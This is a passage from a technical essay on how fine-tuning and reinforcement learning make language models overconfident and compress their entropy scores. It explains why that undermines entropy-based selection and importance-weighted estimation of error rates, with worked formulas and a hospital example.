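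That result is weaker evidence for RLHF's harmlessness than it appears. Zhu and colleagues ran the RLHF stage with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. In their fine-tuning experiments, LoRA largely prevented the loss of calibration that full training caused, so RLHF might have looked harmless because LoRA let the model change so little.

OLMo 2 is an open model family with a published version from each training stage, so its calibration can be compared across stages. On TriviaQA, Tan and colleagues found an ECE of 16.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter model after SFT, 19.6 after DPO and 21.2 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The later stages increased the error, but about three quarters of the final error was already present after SFT.

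Results for the branching factor are similar but less consistent. When OLMo 2 wrote stories, SFT lowered the branching factor of the 7-billion-parameter model by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO had the larger effect, lowering it by 25.6% compared with 14.9% for SFT. In another open set of models that Yang and colleagues examined, SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or RLHF then lowered it to 2.17. Developers' choices of data and settings evidently matter as much as which training stage they use.

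Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is more troubling because it can narrow the gap in a model's confidence between right and wrong answers. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with GRPO, a widely used method of this type. Before training, the model generally gave correct responses a higher average log-probability per token than incorrect ones. After training, both averages were higher and the gap between them was smaller.

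Jin and colleagues also varied how strongly training rewarded or penalized high entropy. A small reward reduced overconfidence, and a larger one reduced it more. Penalizing entropy made overconfidence worse than in ordinary GRPO. Because they changed this setting deliberately and overconfidence fell as the reward rose, their experiment is stronger evidence of a causal link than a comparison of finished models from different developers.

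Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found a change in the same direction in Qwen3-8B. During GRPO training, its average confidence on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its overconfidence, measured with a version of ECE that counts only groups of answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy, rose from 31.2 to 36.2 points. The model was therefore already very overconfident on these problems before GRPO, which added comparatively little.

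### What outsiders can measure in closed models

All these figures come from models whose weights anyone can download. For the strongest commercial models, outsiders depend on the developer's reports and what the interface returns. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense searched the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. They call the search illustrative and say they may have missed isolated cases.

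If an interface returns log-probabilities, outsiders can compare the probabilities of multiple-choice letters with an answer key, as researchers do for open models. Otherwise they have to ask the same question repeatedly and count how often each answer appears, or ask the model how sure it is. Stated confidence is a poor substitute for token probabilities. When Proskurina and colleagues tested the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on common-sense questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 1.6 points for its token probabilities and 59.1 for the percentages it stated. Tuning can also move the two errors in opposite directions. On the grade-school science questions, it cut the error in Llama's stated confidence from 33.0 points to 8.5 but slightly raised the error in its token probabilities.

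AA-Omniscience, a test from Artificial Analysis, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted that it didn't know. A model that always guesses can still spread its probability widely over the possible answers. Its high entropy would then correctly flag the guesses. A high rate of guessing is a reason to check a model's entropy scores, but it doesn't show that they are too low.

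The losses were smaller in larger open models. Tan and colleagues found the same pattern in the tuned Qwen2.5 models, whose ECE on TriviaQA fell from 34.1 points at 7 billion parameters to 20.9 at 72 billion. Frontier models might therefore have smaller losses too, but 20.9 points is still a large error. Commercial developers may also use quite different amounts and kinds of reinforcement learning, so the hospital would have to measure its own model.

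### Why optimizing a reward sharpens the distribution

Reinforcement learning gives each answer a numerical reward and adjusts the model to earn more of it. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, which they measure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a single question, the training goal is

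$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the starting model's probability for answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ is the new probability, $R(y)$ is the reward, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the solution step by step. Because the probabilities must sum to one, the derivation adds a multiplier $\lambda$ for that condition and sets the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero:

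$$R(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\log \pi(y)$ gives $\log \pi_0(y) + R(y)/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every answer. The best policy is therefore

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann distribution in physics, where $\beta$ corresponds to temperature, and to work on control theory in the 2000s.

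Suppose the starting model gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B 0.4, and A earns one point more reward. With $\beta = 0.2$, the odds in favour of A are multiplied by $e^{1/0.2} = e^5$, or about 148. The odds rise from 1.5 to about 223, a probability of 0.995, and the entropy falls from 0.673 to 0.029 nats. With a stronger penalty of $\beta = 1$, A would rise only to 0.80. If the reward favoured B instead, with $\beta = 0.2$, B would go from 0.4 to 0.990.

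At the optimum, a modest difference in reward produces near certainty in the favoured answer, whether or not that answer is correct. If the reward always favours the correct answer, the model gives that answer a probability of 0.995, and its confidence is justified. If the reward comes from a model of human preferences that favours the correct answer in 80% of such cases, the trained model will be about 99% sure each time but right only about 80% of the time.

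Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found one way such rewards can go wrong. They added a high confidence rating to one copy of a response and a low rating to another. The reward models, which RLHF uses to score responses, consistently scored the copy with the high rating higher, even when the response was bad. This helps explain why models trained with RLHF state high confidence, but it does not show that reward models directly favour concentrated token probabilities.

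### When several answers are correct

The formula also implies that answers with equal rewards keep their original proportions. Suppose the starting model gives 0.4 to "heart attack", 0.2 to "myocardial infarction" and 0.4 to a wrong diagnosis, and both correct wordings earn a reward of 1. With $\beta = 0.2$, their probabilities become about 0.66 and 0.33, and the wrong diagnosis drops below 0.01. The entropy is then 0.66 nats. In theory, then, a reward for correctness should not force a model to settle on one phrase.

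In practice, models often narrow to a few outputs, and researchers disagree about why. Ma and colleagues argue that maximizing accuracy alone, with no term that protects entropy, leads to a model that puts all its probability on a single correct response. Their proof shows only that such a model is one of the optimal solutions. A model that spreads its probability evenly over ten correct responses earns the same reward, so the objective does not require collapse onto a single response.

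*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure to maximizing expected reward and treats the KL penalty as only opposing it, so developers have to tune the penalty carefully. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a real network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution exactly. In that case, if $\beta$ is small, the training objective favors validity over closeness to the starting model, and a network that always produces one correct output can score better than a more varied one that makes occasional mistakes. This prediction is qualitative, but it fits the observation that trained models lose more variety than the formula implies.

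Confidence on the training questions can also carry over to new ones. Ma and colleagues point out that a network's probabilities change gradually as the question changes, whereas the correct answer can change abruptly. If the hospital edits a question to change the patient's kidney function, the correct dose may halve while the model gives the old dose the same probability as before.

### Narrow fine-tuning data

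Supervised fine-tuning uses no reward, yet it seems to cause much of the overconfidence, so reward can't be the only cause. Pretraining and fine-tuning both use the logarithmic loss, but on different data. In pretraining, a model trains on huge numbers of texts by different writers. If 70% of them continue a phrase one way and 30% another, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, so a model that predicts well is also well calibrated. A fine-tuning set typically has only one response for each instruction. The loss on that example is lowest when the response has a probability of 1, and a model that trains on it several times can get close to that.

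The experiments by Zhu and colleagues fit this account. They compared two instruction datasets, cut to the same size. A GPT model generated Alpaca from 175 starting tasks, and thousands of volunteers wrote OpenAssistant. Full training on Alpaca harmed calibration the most, and in almost all their experiments calibration worsened with each pass through the data. After one pass through OpenAssistant, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the original LLaMA, but later passes reversed the gain. Learning to follow instructions therefore doesn't have to damage calibration, at least at first.

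Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the responses are. When they mapped the responses by meaning, Alpaca's formed dense clusters, while OpenAssistant's were spread more evenly. But the two datasets also differ in style and in who wrote them, and the experiment didn't separate these factors from variety. A cleaner test would have compared a varied selection with a repetitive one from the same source.

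Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found overconfidence on MMLU after instruction tuning in several open model families, whose developers had used different data. Their explanation looks inside the network. They start from a mathematical limit on how large the calibration error can be on unfamiliar data, which includes the term

$$\frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}(\tilde{\Sigma})}$$

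where $d$ is the number of internal features the model uses and $\sigma_{\min}(\tilde{\Sigma})$ is the smallest singular value of the features' covariance matrix. When features become nearly redundant, this value approaches zero and the term grows. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning makes features less diverse, so Huang and colleagues infer that it allows more calibration error.

The argument is suggestive at best. A higher upper limit allows a larger error without causing one, and the mathematics assumes that pairs of features follow a normal distribution. The simpler explanation based on training targets has more direct support, because Huang and colleagues reduced the overconfidence in several models with label smoothing, which sets the target for the reference token slightly below 1.

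### Entropy collapse in reinforcement learning

Entropy collapse is a sharp and lasting fall in a model's token entropy during reinforcement learning. GRPO shows how this can happen. For each problem, the model writes a group of responses, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. A response's advantage is the number of standard deviations its reward lies above or below the group's average. If six of eight responses are correct, the average is 0.75, and the advantage is +0.58 for each correct response and −1.73 for each wrong one. An update raises the probability of the tokens in responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those in responses with a negative advantage.

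The model wrote these responses itself, so they consist mostly of tokens to which it already gave high probability. Rewarding them raises those probabilities further. *SCARL* (2026) describes this with a covariance result that it credits to earlier work by Cui and colleagues: entropy falls when tokens with high log-probabilities also tend to have high advantages. If the successful responses contain mostly unlikely tokens, the same update spreads the distribution out.

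Jin and colleagues found that tokens with positive advantages are the main cause of the entropy collapse, but its severity also depends on how far GRPO lets token probabilities change. GRPO stops encouraging a change in a token's probability once the new probability is more than 20% above or below the old one. When they raised the upper limit to 28%, entropy increased instead of collapsing, because the probabilities of unlikely tokens in correct responses could rise further. When they loosened the lower limit to 28% instead, the probabilities of unlikely tokens in wrong responses could fall further, and entropy collapsed more severely than in any other setting they tried.

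The training data also affected entropy, which fell further when Jin and colleagues trained on fewer problems, and usually further still when they chose similar problems instead of a random selection of the same size. Accuracy fell much less. A model trained on about 600 problems performed about as well as one trained on 17,000, so developers who look only at accuracy could pick the small set without noticing the larger drop in entropy.

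A model can also get better at reasoning without its entropy collapsing. In one run, Jin and colleagues automatically adjusted the reward for entropy to keep entropy near its level before training. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME kept improving and ended higher than in the run where entropy collapsed. This was one model trained on mathematics, but one case is enough to show that accuracy can improve without collapse.

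### Confidence in text presented as the model's own

A model can also be more confident in an answer because the answer appears in its own turn of the conversation. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed their six tuned models MMLU questions, each with one of its four options filled in as the answer, and asked whether that answer was correct. The answer appeared either as the model's own reply or in the user's message. The probability of "true" was on average 15.8 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's reply, and ECE was 9.8 points higher.

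They did this with all four options in turn, including those the model would not have chosen, so the effect can't be due only to the model having good reasons for its choice. Because only one option can be correct, the four confidences should add up to 100%. They added up to between 198% and 315% when the options were presented as the model's replies, and to between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's, depending on how the researchers asked. GPT-5.2, a closed model, showed the same bias on MMLU, with a difference of 7.6 points in the probability of "true" and 11.2 points in the percentages it stated.

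This bias mainly affects evaluators who ask a model to grade an answer it has already written. First-token entropy is measured before the model writes its answer, so the bias can't explain low values there. A related effect could contribute in longer answers, where each token follows text the model has already written. Yang and colleagues tested this by replacing the beginning of a model's output with random tokens and letting the model continue. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model added more of its own text. This happened in both base and tuned models, although the tuned ones started with a lower branching factor and narrowed at a different speed. Some of the low entropy late in a long answer therefore comes from the way language models build on their own text, and would remain even if the hospital switched to a base model.

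## What a narrow range of scores does to selection

Overconfidence lowers entropy scores and crowds them together. With two possible answers, entropy runs from 0 to 0.693 nats. It is 0.325 if the model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.9, 0.056 at 0.99 and 0.008 at 0.999. If a base model's confidence on a set of questions ranges from 0.6 to 0.9, and tuning moves it to between 0.99 and 0.999, the scores go from covering half of the possible range to covering 7%.

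The effect of a narrow range of scores depends on how evaluators use them. If they select the 100 highest-scoring examples, only the order matters. If they sample examples at random with probability proportional to score, the ratios between scores matter too, so compressing the scores without changing their order can make the sampling nearly uniform.

### When squeezed scores keep their order

Suppose tuning cubes the model's odds on every two-option question, so that odds of 9 to 1 become 729 to 1. A confidence of 0.6 then rises to 0.77, and a confidence of 0.9 rises to 0.999. All the entropies fall, but ranking the questions by entropy gives the same order as before, so the same 100 go to the physician.

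When questions have more than two possible answers, narrowing the range of entropy scores can change their ranking, even if the same transformation is applied to every question. For example, a model might split its probability evenly between two of four answers on one question, for an entropy of 0.693 nats, and assign probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 on another, for an entropy of 0.940. Cubing the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to one leaves the first entropy unchanged but cuts the second to 0.059, which reverses their order.

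Sampling noise can do more damage, because it can easily exceed the gaps between low scores. Suppose each of the hospital's questions has two options, and the model's confidence is 0.999 on 9,900 questions and 0.9 on the other 100. An exact entropy score would send the physician those 100. An evaluator who instead averages the negative log-probabilities of ten sampled answers will see the unlikely answer once on about 99 of the 9,900 easy questions, and each of those will score 0.69. Only about 7 of the 100 uncertain questions will score higher, so the other 93 places on the list will go to easy questions that happened to draw the unlikely answer. Taking the entropy of the answer counts instead would put about 47 of the uncertain questions on the list.

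Ties are common when uncertainty is scored from sampled answers. In *The Alignment Tax*, Mingyi Liu (2026) drew ten answers per question from a tuned model on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. On 40% of the 790 questions, all ten answers fell into one group when sorted by overlapping word pairs, so the entropy over groups was exactly zero. Raising the temperature to 1.5 lowered that share only to 38%. The usual measure of how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones is AUROC, the chance that a random wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a random right one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On the tied questions, entropy over groups has an AUROC of 0.5 because every question has the same score, while average token entropy reached 0.603.

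Ties at the bottom of the list do not change the top. If 4,000 of the hospital's 10,000 questions tie at zero, the other 6,000 are still ranked, and the physician has time for only 100. But the physician will never see any errors among the 4,000.

### Whether wrong answers still score higher

A model can be badly calibrated and still give every right answer a higher confidence than every wrong one. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, give the example of a model whose confidence is always 0.9 when right and 0.8 when wrong. They tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded the probability of the chosen letter. Ranking examples by the uncertainty this probability implies gives the same order as ranking them by entropy when there are two options, and usually a similar order when there are four.

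Most of the models were clearly overconfident, but their probabilities usually helped distinguish wrong answers from right ones. Among the ten most accurate models, the AUROC was significantly above chance in 99 of 100 combinations of model, benchmark and prompt. AUROC rose with accuracy (correlation 0.83), from 0.52 for Falcon 7B, which answered 29% of questions correctly, to 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo, which answered 87% correctly. Calibration error had no significant correlation with accuracy, so Plaut and colleagues expected better models to improve at ranking right answers above wrong ones but not at calibration.

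Mixtral 8x7B and SOLAR 10.7B are exceptions to the correlation. They answered more than two thirds of the questions correctly but had an AUROC of only about 0.6. The study shows that tuned models' probabilities are useful for ranking, but it included no base models, so it doesn't show whether tuning made the ranking better or worse.

Newer open models show the same combination. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) tested five models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GLM-4 families on seven tasks. Average AUROC ranged from 0.75 to 0.81, and average calibration error from 11 to 26 percentage points. For free-text answers, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" as its confidence. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-4B-Instruct had a confidence below 0.1 on 25% of the questions and above 0.9 on about 69%, so moving a cutoff from 0.1 to 0.9 would change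 whether an answer goes to a human for only about 6% of them. A hospital with a fixed budget should rank the answers instead of looking for a cutoff.

Ranking also gets harder when all the questions are hard. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, compared seven models on MMLU questions in English and in 16 African languages. The AUROC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages, where the models were right half as often. On the hardest tenth of the English questions, the AUROC fell to 0.54. Much of the apparent skill in English therefore came from telling easy questions from hard ones. Ranking might help much less with a pool of specialist medical questions of similar difficulty than a general benchmark would suggest.

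Grimbly fitted a curve for each language that converts the model's confidence into a better estimate of its accuracy. This cut the calibration error in the African languages from 43 points to about 5, but because the curve always rises, it can't change the order of the answers. The share of African-language questions that the models could answer while keeping to their English error rate stayed below 8%.

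All these AUROC figures compare answers to different questions, which is what choosing examples to label requires. Using entropy to pick the best of several answers to one question is a different task. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) compares the two tasks on competition mathematics and graduate-level science, using negative entropy and three other certainty scores. In all 60 combinations of model, test and score, answers were ranked better across questions than within them, although the difference was statistically clear in only 34.

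### Confident failures in generated code

Code is a harder test because a program can consist almost entirely of predictable tokens and still fail because of one bad decision. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) describes a program that should compare every pair of items in a list but compares only neighbors. Its average token confidence was about the same as that of a correct program for the same task.

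In tests of four tuned code models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the entropies of passing and failing programs overlapped heavily on two benchmarks of short functions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Average entropy separated the two groups with an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.64. None of the 17 uncertainty measures computed from generated programs exceeded an AUROC of 0.70 for any model on either benchmark. Looking only at each program's least confident tokens did not reliably identify failures either.

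On BigCodeBench, a harder benchmark, the entropy ranking was partly reversed. CodeLlama passed 6.5% of the 1,140 tasks and QwenCoder 8.2%, so a random tenth of the programs would contain about seven passing ones for CodeLlama and nine for QwenCoder. The tenth with the lowest entropy contained none for either model. Reviewers who started with the most uncertain programs would have reached these failures last. QwenCoder's entropy worked much better on MBPP+, where its pass rate was 66% overall and 79% among the most certain tenth. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a result on one benchmark will hold on another, even for the same model.

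The kind of task matters outside code too. Mingyi Liu found that average token entropy had an AUROC of 0.724 on grade-school mathematics problems, but only 0.52 on TruthfulQA as a whole.

The code study also compares base and tuned versions of the same model, which Plaut and colleagues did not. On MBPP+, tuning halved the average entropy of OpenCoder's failing programs, from 0.475 to 0.240. Its AUROC went from 0.49 to 0.52, a change too small to distinguish from chance. DeepSeekCoder also became more certain of its failing programs, but its AUROC rose from 0.44 to 0.57. In these two models, tuning compressed the scores without worsening their ranking, which was already poor in the base versions.

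### The best chance of selection

A lottery needs more than a good order. Suppose evaluators draw questions with replacement, and question $i$ has a loss of $\ell_i$ and a chance $q_i$ of coming up on each draw. To estimate the average loss $R$ over $N$ questions, they divide the loss by $N q_i$, which applies the importance weight. The estimate from a single draw is correct on average, because each question's chance cancels its weight:

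$$\sum_i q_i \cdot \frac{\ell_i}{N q_i} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ell_i = R$$

Its variance is the average of its square minus the square of its average:

$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i \frac{\ell_i^2}{q_i} - R^2$$

Only the first term depends on the chances. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and because the chances sum to one,

$$\left(\sum_i \ell_i\right)^2 = \left(\sum_i \frac{\ell_i}{\sqrt{q_i}}\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2 \le \sum_i \frac{\ell_i^2}{q_i}$$

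The two sides are equal when $q_i$ is proportional to $\ell_i$. The first term of the variance is then $R^2$, so the variance is zero. Farquhar and colleagues proved the corresponding result for drawing without replacement.

Evaluators don't know the losses, so Kossen and colleagues put the expected loss in their place, and with a logarithmic loss this leads to entropy. The expected loss is the natural guess, but it does not minimize the variance. If the loss on a question is uncertain, $\ell_i^2$ in the variance formula becomes its expected value, and the best chances are

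$$q_i \propto \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\ell_i^2]}$$

*Importance sampling based active learning for parametric seismic fragility curve estimation* (2021), a paper from earthquake engineering, derives this rule. For a two-option question and a perfectly calibrated model, it gives much flatter chances than entropy does:

| Confidence | Entropy (expected log loss) | Root of expected squared log loss |
|---|---|---|
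| 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.735 |
| 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.461 |
| 0.999 | 0.008 | 0.218 |

Sampling by entropy makes the first question 41 times as likely to be chosen as the last, but the best ratio is about 3.4. It therefore picks confident answers too rarely even when the model's confidence is justified, and overconfidence makes this problem worse.

The difference is just as clear when evaluators want an error rate, with a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected squared loss is then the probability of error, $e_i$, and the best sampling probabilities are proportional to $\sqrt{e_i}$. Sampling in proportion to $e_i$ itself makes the first term of the variance $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i e_i$, the same as for uniform sampling, so on average an evaluator would gain nothing from it even if they knew every $e_i$ exactly.

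### Why a low-scored error gets a large weight

In practice, evaluators draw without replacement, because checking the same answer twice wastes a label. The levelled unbiased risk estimator (LURE), which Farquhar and colleagues introduced, adjusts the weights for a pool that shrinks with every draw. Rearranged slightly from the form that Berrada and colleagues give, the estimate from $M$ labels is

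$$\hat{R}_{\text{LURE}} = \frac{v_1 \ell_1 + \dots + v_M \ell_M}{M}, \qquad v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\cdot\frac{1-r_m}{r_m}$$

Here $\ell_m$ is the loss on the question picked at draw $m$, and $q_m$ is the probability that it was picked. Dividing $q_m$ by $1/(N-m+1)$, the probability if all remaining questions were equally likely, gives $r_m = (N-m+1)\,q_m$. When they are equally likely, $r_m$ and the weight are both 1, as in an ordinary average. If the question had a tenth of that probability, the weight is close to 10.

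Suppose the average entropy in the hospital's pool is 0.1 nats, and the first question drawn has a confidence of 0.999 and an entropy of 0.008. Its weight is about 12.5. If the answer is right, the loss is zero and the weight has no effect. If it is wrong, the label adds 12.5 percentage points to the estimated error rate, because the estimate averages over only 100 labels. At a confidence of 0.9999, it would add about 97 points.

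The estimate needs large weights to be correct on average. If the pool contains 100 wrong answers with a confidence of 0.999, they account for one percentage point of the true error rate. About 92% of runs will include none of them and underestimate the error rate by roughly a point. The other 8% will usually include one and overestimate it by more than 11 points.

### One pool with different scores

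A small example separates the effects of order and scale. A model gets 10 of 100 questions wrong. An acquisition function gives 90 questions a score of 0.05 and the other 10 a score of 0.5, and evaluators draw with replacement in proportion to the scores. The scores add up to 9.5, so each low-scored question has a chance of 0.05/9.5, or 0.00526, and each high-scored one has a chance of 0.0526. If 8 of the 10 errors have high scores, the variance per draw is

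$$\frac{1}{100^2}\left(\frac{2}{0.00526} + \frac{8}{0.0526}\right) - 0.1^2 = 0.043$$

Uniform sampling has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.090. The last column of the table shows how many labels each variance would require to match the precision of 100 uniformly sampled labels.

| Low and high scores | Errors with high scores | Variance per draw | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | – | 0.090 | 100 |
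| 0.05 and 0.5 | 8 of 10 | 0.043 | 48 |
| 0.05 and 0.5 | 4 of 10 | 0.112 | 124 |
| 0.050 and 0.055 | 8 of 10 | 0.084 | 93 |
| 0.0005 and 0.5 | 8 of 10 | 2.016 | 2,240 |

With scores of 0.05 and 0.5, the lottery saves about half the labels if 8 of the 10 errors have high scores, but does worse than uniform sampling if only 4 do. It does worse even though the error rate is still much higher among the 10 high-scored questions (4 in 10) than among the rest (6 in 90). The break-even point is between 5 and 6 high-scored errors. Taking the square root of the scores makes the lottery much safer. The variance is then 0.045 with 8 high-scored errors, almost as low as before, and 0.078 with 4, which is lower than with uniform sampling.

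The last two rows of the table narrow the range of scores in different ways. Both keep the order and the 8 high-scored errors, so an evaluator who took the 10 highest scores would pick the same questions from either row. Scores of 0.050 and 0.055 are close together and away from zero. Their ratio is so close to 1 that the random draw is nearly uniform, so evaluators lose most of the benefit but risk little.

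Scores near zero are dangerous because their ratios can be huge even when the differences between them are tiny. With scores of 0.0005 and 0.5, a high-scored question is 1,000 times as likely to be selected as a low-scored one. If the example is scaled up to the hospital's 10,000 questions in the same proportions, about 98% of runs with 100 labels would miss every low-scored error. Nearly all of those runs would estimate an error rate between 7% and 9%, when the true rate is 10%. In the remaining 2% of runs, a single low-scored error would add about 101 percentage points to the estimate, pushing it above 100%. A hospital that repeated the test a few times would probably get similar estimates and see no sign of a problem.

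Image classifiers had this problem before researchers tried active testing on language models. When Kossen and colleagues compared entropy with the true loss of a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, entropy was too low by orders of magnitude for some confident errors. They set a minimum chance of selection to keep the weights bounded. In another experiment, they trained two kinds of network on only 250 images each. Sampling by entropy gave better estimates than random sampling for a Bayesian network, which is designed to represent its own uncertainty, but worse estimates for an ordinary network on pictures of clothing. Liu and colleagues later attributed LURE's failure on free-text answers from language models to the same kind of excessively large weights.

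## Separating uncertainty about meaning from variety of wording

The other suspected fault in entropy scores is that they count variety of wording as uncertainty. Entropy rises when a model splits its probability between "Give 5 mg" and "The dose is 5 mg", just as it does when the split is between 5 mg and 10 mg, but only uncertainty about the dose is a reason to send the question to the physician.

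### How sequence entropy splits in two

Let $y$ be the text of an answer and $c$ its meaning, and assume that every text has exactly one meaning. The probability of a text is then the probability of its meaning times the probability of that wording, given the meaning:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(c \mid x)\; p(y \mid c, x)$$

Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Averaging over all the answers the model might give yields the sequence entropy:

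$$H(Y \mid x) = H(C \mid x) + \sum_c p(c \mid x)\, H(Y \mid c, x)$$

The first term is the semantic entropy, the entropy over meanings. The second is the average entropy of the wordings within each meaning, which does not indicate whether the model is certain or correct. It would be the same if the model put nearly all its probability on the right dose, put nearly all of it on a wrong one, or split it between the two, as long as the wording varied equally for each dose.

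*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023), which introduced semantic entropy for language models, gives a small example. Asked for the capital of France, a model answers "Paris" with a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The sequence entropy is 0.943 nats. Grouping the two Paris answers gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of 0.325 nats, so the other 0.618 nats came from differences in wording.

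The wording term can't be negative, so grouping by meaning never raises the entropy. Niu and Zhang (2024), in *A Mathematical Theory of Semantic Communication*, prove the same inequality for messages sent over a channel. If the receiver needs only the meaning, a sender can compress a message below the classical information theory limit for reproducing it exactly.

### Two questions in the wrong order

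Suppose the hospital's pool contains two questions. On question A, the model is certain of the answer but has four equally likely ways to write it, each six tokens long. On question B, it is split evenly between two doses, with one wording for each. The table gives both questions' scores in nats.

| Score | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy over meanings | 0 | 0.693 |
| Sequence entropy | 1.386 | 0.693 |
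| Entropy per token, if B's answer is one token | 0.231 | 0.693 |
| Entropy per token, if B's answer is a fixed twelve-token sentence | 0.231 | 0.058 |

Sequence entropy ranks A first, and sampling in proportion to it would make A twice as likely to be drawn as B. Averaging over tokens reverses the order if the model answers B with a bare number, because A's 1.386 nats are divided by six and B's 0.693 by one. If the model instead writes the dose in a sentence whose other eleven tokens are predictable, B's 0.693 nats are divided by twelve. A is then four times as likely to be drawn as B, which is worse than before averaging.

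Dividing by length shrinks both the meaning term and the wording term by a factor that depends on the style of the answer. The wording term is still there, and whether the ranking improves depends on chance.

### Synonyms that compete with a listed answer

Wording also causes trouble in multiple-choice tests if evaluators score the text of each option instead of its letter. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A language model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", a good answer that is not an option. That leaves little for the rare phrase "whirlpool bath", so "puddle" can score higher. In another example, GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America,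 but ranked "Canada" higher when "USA" was written as "U.S. of A."

Their remedy is to divide each option's probability by the probability it would have without the question:

$$\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

Here $x_{\text{domain}}$ is a short neutral prompt such as "the answer is:". The correction keeps a phrase from scoring low merely because it is rare. On CommonsenseQA, the benchmark that the bath question comes from, it raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 61.0% to 66.7%, and the accuracy of a 2.7-billion-parameter version from 33.2% to 44.7%. But on HellaSwag, where models choose the ending of a passage, it lowered the largest model's accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%.

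*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competition from other wordings can't change the model's choice if the total probability of all strings outside the list of options is smaller than the gap between the top two options. For example, if a model gives its first option a probability of 0.7, its second 0.05 and unlisted strings 0.25, the first option stays ahead even if every unlisted string is a synonym of the second.

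Under that condition, the probability of the unlisted strings can't change which option the model chooses, but it can change the entropy. Rescaling 0.7 and 0.05 to sum to one gives an entropy of 0.24 nats. If the unlisted strings all meant the same as the first option, the entropy over meanings would be 0.20 nats, and if they all meant the same as the second, it would be 0.61. An evaluator who ranks questions by entropy therefore can't ignore the missing probability here, though one who needs only the model's answer can.

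### Why low scores can still be inflated

Overconfidence lowers the part of entropy that comes from uncertainty about meaning, while varied wording raises the part that comes from wording, so one fault does not correct for the other. In the earlier example, a model split its probability between "heart attack", "myocardial infarction" and a wrong diagnosis. Its sequence entropy was 1.055 nats, with 0.673 from meaning and 0.382 from wording. After training that rewarded both correct names equally, the total fell to 0.662 nats, with 0.029 from meaning and 0.634 from wording. The total dropped by more than a third, while wording's share of it rose from 36% to 96%.

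In a pool of such questions, every score would be lower after tuning. The remaining differences would mostly reflect how many names each answer has.

Real training also narrows wording, for example by teaching stock openings, so wording's true share of the entropy is probably less extreme than in the calculation. No study seems to have measured how much of a tuned model's entropy comes from wording. The closest evidence is in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), which follows models through post-training on 15 tasks. The effective number of different meanings among 16 sampled answers fell from about 3.4 in the base model to about 1.8 in the final ones, and to 1.3 and 1.4 on two mathematics tests. A measure of variety in vocabulary and phrasing stayed level or rose. These diversity measures don't convert into nats, but like the calculation, they suggest that uncertainty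 about meaning shrinks faster than variety of wording.

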